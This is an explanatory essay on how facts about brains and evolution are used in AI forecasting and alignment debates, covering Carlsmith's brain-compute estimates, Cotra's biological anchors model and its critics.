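# Arguments from brains and evolution in AI forecasting and alignment

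## What a living example can prove about AI

Arguments from brains and evolution about artificial intelligence (AI) start from the facts that human brains exist and that natural selection produced them. Forecasters use these facts to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, might arrive and how much computation it will take. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use the same facts to reason about what goals a very capable AI would end up with. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a version of the argument in 1976, and the philosopher David Chalmers set it out as premises and a conclusion in 2010.

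All of these arguments rest on an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is possible. The usual comparison is with flight. In a 1909 deposition reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright recalled that when he and his brother took up the problem in 1899, people treated human flight as the standard of impossibility. The brothers came to think otherwise because "thousands of the most dissimilar body structures" were flying every day. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Moravec's argument that birds, bats and insects demonstrated flight before people mastered it, and that evolved intelligence should give engineers the same confidence about AI.

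### Four inferences from a bird

Somebody watching a bird in 1899 could have drawn any of four conclusions about flying machines:

- Heavier-than-air flight is possible.
- Flight costs no more than it took to get birds into the air (an upper bound).
- A flying machine will need about as much of something, such as energy or engine power, as a bird does (an estimate).
- A flying machine will turn out like a bird, with flapping wings, say, or a talent for catching fish (a prediction of outcome).

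Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. People arguing about AI often shift from one claim to another because the same brain seems to support them all.

A real case shows that something is possible as long as it came about through ordinary physics, which is why Chalmers specified that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously". The argument for AI adds that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, grants this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects it, arguing that the builders of AGI would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. That objection applies only to machines whose makers need such a model. Airplanes flew before anyone had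 a full theory of flapping flight, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, found a history of flapping machines that still lists the theory as an outstanding problem.

An existence proof also cannot show that something is impossible. A nineteenth-century writer in Popular Science observed that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and assumed that animals are far better machines than any people could hope to make. The writer concluded that a craft weighing 300 pounds or more, with its engine and a person aboard, would never fly. But the heaviest flying bird shows only that flight is possible at 50 pounds.

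An upper bound holds only if it counts all the resources used and engineers can repeat the process that used them. Counting only the grain a pigeon burns on a mile of flight leaves out the resources needed to grow the pigeon and the millions of years of selection behind it. Similarly, the computation needed to run an AI system doesn't include the computation needed to create it, which can be far greater. Carlsmith surveyed estimates of the computation that would match the brain's performance, and he stresses that such a figure suggests a budget is big enough only for someone who already has the right software. His example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition system that uses about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

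Including evolution in the estimate of resources needed accounts for what is missing, but then it is unclear whether anyone could repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence might have required trials on many planets, with Earth one of the lucky few. In that case, an estimate based on Earth's history alone is too low because it omits the failures elsewhere, and engineers who reran that history once would probably not produce intelligence. Even an upper bound that includes everything needed and is based on a repeatable process may not help with planning, since it can be trillions of times higher than the resources actually required.

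An estimate ("about this much") needs something further, a reason to think that engineers will do neither much better nor much worse than nature on the quantity in question. Flight shows how much depends on which quantity one picks. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared how much mass various flyers carry how far on a joule of energy. The Wright Flyer managed 0.022 to 0.061 kilogram-metres per joule and a Boeing 747-400 manages 0.39 to 0.83, while one of the animals in the comparison scored 1.4 to 3. On the middle estimates, then, the first airplane was about fifty times less efficient than that animal, and the jumbo jet is about four times less efficient. Between the best natural and the best engineered flyer the gap on this measure is under a factor of ten, but it is about a factor of a thousand if one counts distance per joule and ignores the load, as the group reports in *How energy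 efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*

Estimating the Wright Flyer's fuel consumption from a bird's would have given a badly wrong answer. The power-to-weight ratio of birds would have been a much better guide to when powered flight would arrive. A contributor to Scientific American proposed this ratio as a test in 1853, arguing that any machine with a lower ratio than birds must fail, and Kokotajlo found that powered flight did arrive at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. But the right quantity is much easier to pick in hindsight, and one success is weak evidence of how often such guesses work.

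We can use a living example to predict an outcome for AI only if the same causes are at work in both. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, notes that an airplane beats a bird on speed, range and cargo but cannot dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. Selection for catching food shaped the owl but not the airliner. Zador concludes that a machine able to do what people do will have to share the brain's design principles, because the tasks we want it to do are so closely fitted to human abilities. That conclusion holds only if no other design can produce those abilities, and birds and airplanes can both cross oceans with different designs.

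Causes that match in outline may still differ too much to produce the same result. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, argue that evolution rerun from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not produce the same results, and that a different process working on different material would be even less likely to. They use this point against people who expect AI to acquire friendship and honesty the way our ancestors did. It applies equally to anyone who predicts from human evolution that AI will go wrong in a particular way, since they too have to identify what caused the outcome in humans and show that AI training shares that cause.

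### How much one case shows

Even where these conditions hold, a case can be strong evidence or none at all. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio. Write H for the general claim and E for what one has observed:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \text{ if } H \text{ is true})}{P(E \text{ if } H \text{ is false})}$$

The new odds on the claim are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

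Some invented numbers show how this works for the claim that a flying machine must flap its wings. If the claim is true, the chance that evolved flyers would flap is high, say 95%. If it is false and propellers work just as well, birds would still flap, because muscle and bone make a good hinge but a poor propeller shaft, so the chance is again 95%. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so someone who gave the claim even odds before looking at any birds should still give it even odds afterward, however many birds they look at.

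Wilbur Wright's observation that insects, birds and bats all fly with quite different wings is stronger evidence. It supports the claim that many different designs can fly, rather than only one rare design. Suppose the observation had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 6% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, so someone who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) moves to odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%.

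The same arithmetic explains why a single example can prove that something is possible. If heavier-than-air flight were impossible, the chance of seeing a bird fly would be zero, so one flying bird proves that it is possible. A single case is much weaker evidence about what usually happens. Suppose two people disagree about whether a process leads to a certain result 90% or 30% of the time. One case with that result has a ratio of 3 in favour of the higher figure, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%. But if somebody chose the case because it had that result, and would have kept looking until they found one, the result was certain to appear on either view and the ratio is 1.

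Kokotajlo applies this kind of test to a common reason for thinking AGI is far off, namely that the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. Suppose a fairly simple artificial network ten times the size of the brain would do. Evolution would probably still have produced a compact and intricate brain, since one ten times larger would burn ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal. So the brain's intricacy is close to equally likely whether AGI needs an intricate design or not, and he counts it as almost no evidence. (This does not show that a simple design is enough. A sceptic can still argue, on other grounds, that some particular feature of the brain is both necessary and hard to reproduce.)

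Human intelligence is harder to interpret as evidence than birds are, because any intelligent beings that evolve will find that evolution produced them, however rarely this happens. On one way of reckoning, our own origin therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, though philosophers disagree about whether this reckoning is right.

### Training, selection and learning

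Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, and these strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The largest networks have billions or trillions of parameters. The design is loosely based on the brain, where nerve cells, or neurons, send electrical pulses to one another across junctions called synapses. Some synapses have more effect on the receiving cell than others.

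Training sets the parameters automatically, usually by gradient descent. The parameters start at random values, and the network processes a batch of examples. The training program measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced it, adjusts each one a little in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. For a language model, a network trained on text, the error measures how badly it predicted what came next. In reinforcement learning, the system instead takes actions, a numerical score called the reward records how well they worked, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

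Natural selection also improves organisms by trial and error, without a designer. Organisms differ, partly because their genes differ, and genes that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Selection tends to increase what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A worker honeybee, for example, normally has no offspring, but she helps her mother, the queen, produce sisters and brothers who carry many of the same genes.

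Selection changes genomes over generations. Within-lifetime learning changes a single brain through experience, and those changes are lost when the animal dies unless they are taught to others. Zador cites an experiment that separates the two. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dug like their biological parents. The burrow design therefore came from selection, although each mouse still has to learn its way around the particular field where it lives.

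Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops, with evolution acting across generations in the outer loop and learning acting within a lifetime in the inner one. Evolution can affect the brain's wiring only through the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Yudkowsky and Soares give this difference great weight.

The human genome is small, at roughly 750 megabytes. It has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. There are four kinds of base, so each takes two bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits in all. (MIT Technology Review starts from 3.2 billion bases and gets 800 megabytes.) Yudkowsky and Soares add that much of the genome is repetitive junk.

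Nobody knows exactly how many neurons the human brain has. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the usual count of 86 billion rests on four brains. After including a second study, of five more brains, he concludes that the average could be anywhere from about 61 to 99 billion. Zador assumes roughly 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or about 10^14 synapses in total. Specifying which neuron a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, find a similar shortfall for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, alone. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has ample room to list every connection among its 302 neurons, but the human genome can hold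 only rules for growing the connections. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, roughly that of a dim light bulb.

People use these facts in four disputed arguments. Some forecasters treat the computation done by the brain, or by evolution, as a bound on how much AGI would need, or even as an estimate of it, while others reject both uses. The second argument is about data. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, which may show that AI could manage with far less, or may only show how much the child's genome had already supplied. The other two arguments are about alignment. Some people note that selection favoured only genetic fitness and yet produced people who want many other things, and they take this as a warning that AI will acquire unintended goals. Others argue from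 the way individual people come to care about honesty or about their friends that a learning system can acquire the values its training encourages.

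## The view that brains and evolution give usable estimates of computing cost

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations on a computer, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nobody has yet measured how many FLOP it takes to build AGI. People who estimate this number from biology argue that the best available evidence comes from brains, the only systems known to have general intelligence, and from evolution, which produced them.

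### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, a thin layer at the back of the eye that processes images before the optic nerve carries the results to the brain. He thought he understood its job, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do the same with 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling that up gives an estimate for the whole brain. As the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Moravec used a figure of about 10^13 in 1988, projected when computers would reach that speed, and predicted human-level AI by 2010.

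The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, notes that the ratio of brain to retina ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore gives between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

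The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to changes in lighting. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would scale to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody has shown that the task requires networks that large.

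### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith did his research for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked what computing speed would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to asking whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. Counting the bricks in an old bridge nearby shows how many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

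The method he trusts most adds up the work of imitating the signals that brain cells send one another. He takes the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an electrical pulse, or spike, about 0.1 to 1 times a second:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{spikes through synapses per second}$$

One FLOP per spike is enough for a simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons gives the same range.

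Carlsmith thinks the range probably covers learning too, because many of the changes that store experience in the brain happen more slowly than spikes. The brain also sends signals in other ways, such as through slower chemical messages and through cells other than neurons. He accepts that these may matter to how well the brain works, but doubts they would add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes. New findings could overturn this judgement. One attempt to reproduce a single neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

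Carlsmith's second method generalises Moravec's, finding a program that does the job of some brain region and scaling its computation up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so recognition would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls two of the inputs "very made-up", so the overlap with the first method's results is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

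The third method uses physics to look for a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. With its 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the brain can erase at most

$$\frac{20\ \text{joules per second}}{3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules per bit}} \approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{bits per second.}$$

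If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At eight bits per FLOP the limit is about 10^21, and with the multiplication circuits in today's chips it is about 10^19. But the brain may not work by anything like FLOP, and in theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing almost nothing. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the brain requires far less computation than these limits allow, mostly because of how much energy its cells use for each signal.

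Carlsmith only sketches the fourth method, which infers computing speed from how fast information moves around the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that the brain's internal communication is no better than that of a V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000 and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, compared this with the same measure for eight supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate, and they differ by a factor of at least 100.

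Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%. On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the middle of his main range. He found the reasons for going below that range stronger than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so a model may not need to follow each one. Evolution was also limited to brains that could grow from an embryo, and could never redesign them from scratch. Carlsmith cautioned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low numbers.

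Other published estimates vary far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, some of which the group finds hard to believe. Much of the spread comes from people asking different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, or copy its workings in software. They got 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of spiking neurons, 10^22 for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry. Copying a system's workings can take far more computation than matching its performance, just as simulating every molecule in a pocket calculator would take vastly more than doing its sums. The lower estimates are therefore the relevant ones for anyone who cares only about performance. Eric Drexler compared AI programs with parts of the brain that do similar jobs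 and put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15 FLOP/s.

### From running a brain to training one

Moravec's method leaves out how hard it is to create the software. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. As Carlsmith notes, a forecast that includes the computation needed for training therefore begins to quantify that difficulty. This is probably the best argument for the whole approach.

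Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Her estimate combined six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate the amount needed.

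The simplest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 2020 prices of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much computation would have cost $10 million. DeepMind had already used a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft.

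Cotra expected training to take much more computation than this, since machines learned from experience much less efficiently than people. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with help from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. She therefore set the median for this "lifetime anchor" a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP.

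She then adjusted the estimate because no one had yet built transformative AI. Companies could easily have paid for training runs somewhat larger than AlphaStar's, and if that were enough for transformative AI, one of them would presumably have built it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

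### The anchors Cotra trusted most

Three of the six anchors take only the brain's running speed from biology and get the training cost from experience with neural networks. Cotra's formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the computation the system does per second of its own experience. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. Christiano had found that engineered devices tend to use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but a useful AI could do without many skills our ancestors needed to survive.

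P is the number of parameters, for which her central value was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She got it from the typical ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with the number of parameters. With α at 0.8, her central value, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. The brain's speed enters the formula twice, because a faster system also has more parameters and so needs more data. If the estimate of the speed is off by a factor of ten, the estimate of training computation is off by a factor of nearly a hundred. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 for the speed therefore gives a range of about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for training computation.

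H is the horizon length, the amount of experience a system needs before it gets a meaningful signal of how well it did. A language model predicting the next word gets that signal almost immediately, so H is about a second. Someone who starts a company may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea. Each stretch of length H counts as one piece of training data, so a long horizon requires far more computation per piece.

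Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon comes from evolution. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection had probably given us that ability over many generations. Selection depends on whether animals survive and reproduce, so its horizon was months or years. The horizon could be shorter if a system learned by imitating experts, learned from people who can tell which immediate steps will help later, or learned short steps of reasoning and chained them together. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

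She used three ranges for the horizon H, which were short (1 to 1,000 seconds), medium (about 17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked through the central values in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra's post announcing her work. These values imply about 10^13 pieces of data and training compute of 10^29 FLOP times H. Cotra's own results centre on roughly 10^30 FLOP times H, and Shah suspected that the difference arose because she used whole probability distributions. Her medians were 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long.

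The genome anchor uses the same formula and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains, and engineers might manage something similar. The anchor's median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical, partly because mouse genomes are as large as ours. If genome size determined how much computation training needs, then training a mouse-sized network to pick up new video games as fast as a person does would have cost only a little over $2 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

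### The evolution anchor and its worms

The last anchor is the computation done by every animal brain since neurons first appeared. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any one time she used nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. There are about 10^21 of them alive today, and she credited each with 10^4 FLOP/s, since the well-studied species *C. elegans* has only about 7,500 synapses:

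$$10^{21}\ \text{worms} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

$$10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra's total for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives it as 10^45 and other figures circulate. Worm-like animals account for practically all of Cotra's total, because she treated the average ancestor as equivalent to a nematode and there were no people for nearly all of the period. All the human brains alive today add up to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, somewhat less than the worms' combined rate.

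Some critics think this makes the number meaningless. Today's nematodes are not our ancestors, and what goes on in their nervous systems has little to do with how human intelligence arose. This is a good objection to using 10^41 as an estimate of the computation AGI will require, because nothing about worms gives us reason to think engineers will need about that much.

The objection is weak against using the number as an upper bound. An estimate of all the computation animal brains have ever done also covers whatever part of it mattered. Including irrelevant computation, such as that done by worms, makes the bound looser. But even if 99% of the total was irrelevant, the remaining 10^39 is still higher than the median of any other anchor. Alexander found the calculation absurd but accepted it as an upper bound in Astral Codex Ten.

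A bigger problem for Cotra's upper bound is that she counted only the activity of nervous systems, although rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the bodies and surroundings that decided which animals survived. She acknowledged other possible omissions, such as the precursors of neurons. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in obvious ways, with smaller populations and clearer tests of the abilities they wanted, but she did not lower her estimate for this, partly to make up for what she might have missed. The bound also assumes that one rerun would be enough, which may be false if intelligence rarely evolves.

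Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated evolution's total computation from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun instead of from a count of animals. They got an upper limit of 6 × 10^40 FLOP when they converted energy to computation at the human brain's rate, and 2 × 10^40 when they used the rate for the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. However, their rates depend on the same uncertain estimates of the brain's speed, and they found it hard to make progress on how much computation it would take to simulate an environment.

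Cotra had a separate reason to think 10^41 FLOP would be enough. She estimated that all the computation that went into AlphaStar amounts to less than one second of evolutionary history. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons, but it was plainly more capable than they were.

### Why she averaged anchors she doubted

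Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which was her probability that it correctly described the least computation that would do the job in 2020.

| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
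| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

She doubted several of these anchors but included them because she could not rule them out, and leaving one out would have given it a probability of zero. For the anchors in the table that require the most computation, she estimated how likely it was that a given amount *or less* would be enough. She put this at 80% for the long-horizon anchor and 90% for the evolution anchor, so the evolution anchor's weight is the difference, 10%. That weight covers any successful training run of about that size, whatever its design, and not only one that replays evolution.

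David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, objected to the averaging. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes him as arguing that the anchors all measure the same thing. The standard way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity, on his account, is to multiply their probability distributions, which gives more weight to values that are plausible under all of them. If two equally uncertain measurements centre on 10^28 and 10^41, multiplying them gives a single peak near 3 × 10^34, far from both centres, whereas averaging leaves two separate peaks.

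Multiplying probability distributions makes sense when they measure the same thing, as two readings of one thermometer do. Commenters replied, correctly given what Cotra's weights mean, that her anchors are rival hypotheses, and that the first transformative system cannot have both a short horizon and a long one. But the quality of an average depends on which hypotheses are included and how they are weighted, and Cotra said that her weights rested on intuitions that others might not share. The choice may matter less than it seems. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

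### Turning a cost into a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated how fast the required computation would become affordable. She made three assumptions:

- **Algorithms:** better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years. Researchers had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress because nobody can directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. She had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.
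- **Prices:** the price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- **Spending:** the most anyone will spend on one training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

A simplified example shows how these combine. At 2020 prices, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP would cost $3 × 10^17, far more than the world produces in a year. If algorithms and prices each improve twofold every two and a half years, each will have improved about a thousandfold by 2045. The computation would then cost about a million times less, or $300 billion, which on Cotra's assumptions someone would be willing to pay by then. Forecasters use the term *effective compute* for the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

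The full model repeats this comparison for every year and every anchor. It gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative system by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra guessed that possible delays from other inputs, such as data, roughly balanced the chance that someone would find a cheaper route, and she rounded the median to 2050, which now looks late. She thought a reasonable person could put the median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

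Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model but still found it very useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains that he valued it for the limits it set on when transformative AI might arrive. For that purpose, the evolution anchor must be high enough to serve as an upper bound on the computing needed, but AI training does not have to resemble evolution.

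## The view that biology shows AI is possible but cannot date it

Some critics of the biological anchors accept that brains prove AGI is possible, but deny that brains are much help in predicting when it will arrive. The best-known version of this view is in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a response to Cotra's report. Yudkowsky expects AGI eventually, since "the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". But he compares predicting when it will arrive to predicting when a pandemic will start. People could foresee that a serious pandemic would come, but even in October 2019 nobody could have said that it would start the next month.

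### Whether training can produce a human mind

Even if a computer could do whatever a brain does, finding the right program might be impossible in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, but argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no one could find the right program by training on data. They offer a proof that the task is intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases.

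The proof concerns an imaginary engineer who wants a program that behaves like a person. The engineer has flawless examples of situations and of what people did in them, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin ε:

$$P(\text{humanlike response}) \ \ge\ \frac{\text{number of humanlike responses}}{\text{number of possible responses}} + \epsilon$$

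van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The puzzle consists of strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to find out which. Anyone who had the engineer's learning method could train it on some of the strings and test it on others, and a score above chance would settle the matter. A fast learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the method cannot exist. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

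Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The strings in the puzzle can come from almost any process, whereas the engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore work on human behaviour without solving the puzzle. Guerzhoy points out that if we replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, although they learned to do so years ago.

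I find no way around this objection in the published proof.

The proof covers the worst case, and a task that is very hard in the worst case can be manageable in the cases people meet. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives another example, a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest. They showed that deciding whether a network with two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is intractable in the worst case. Engineers nonetheless routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

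A defender could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But a machine could fail at this and still be generally intelligent. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not that it is feasible.

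Even a repaired proof would leave other routes to AGI open, because it concerns copying a particular pattern of behaviour. Evolution produced people without having such a pattern to match, and a machine could do nearly all human cognitive work without behaving much like a human. The proof's standard for success is also so low that today's language models appear to meet it, since they usually write sensible text even though almost every possible string of letters is gibberish. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems look humanlike only in lenient tests and go wrong in a vast number of other situations.

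The objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world* is that nobody could model a brain well enough, which is compatible with the mind being physical. Landgrebe and Smith argue that simulating a brain would require the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. They also reject training on data as an alternative, because it works reliably only when the future resembles the data, and human life keeps changing. But people also learn only from the past, and they cope with new situations well enough. That ability evolved without anyone measuring particles. This doesn't show that engineers will reproduce it soon, so the objection is stronger against a confident date for AGI than against its possibility.

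### Yudkowsky's case against the numbers

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. As knowledge grows, AGI requires less computing power, and it becomes feasible once the growing supply meets that requirement. Moravec could graph the supply, but nobody can graph the other two. Yudkowsky compares studying the one measurable quantity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

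He also argues that matching the brain on some quantity means little if a computer uses that quantity differently. For example, nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thinks computation seems a better basis for comparison only because we know less about how brains use it than about how they use energy.

The wattage example shows that forecasters cannot use just any quantity the brain consumes, but it does not show that computation is as poor a guide as energy. Training a neural network with more computation tends to make it more capable, which is some reason to think that computation matters to intelligence in a way that wattage does not. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, adds that the computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour has grown by only a few, so he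 thinks forecasters are right to give computing power the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing better algorithms, so forecasters cannot leave their work out.

Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind as capable as the brain that uses fewer operations per second. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A computer can do billions of steps in sequence. It can also imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a brain cannot in general do a thousand sequential steps at once, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

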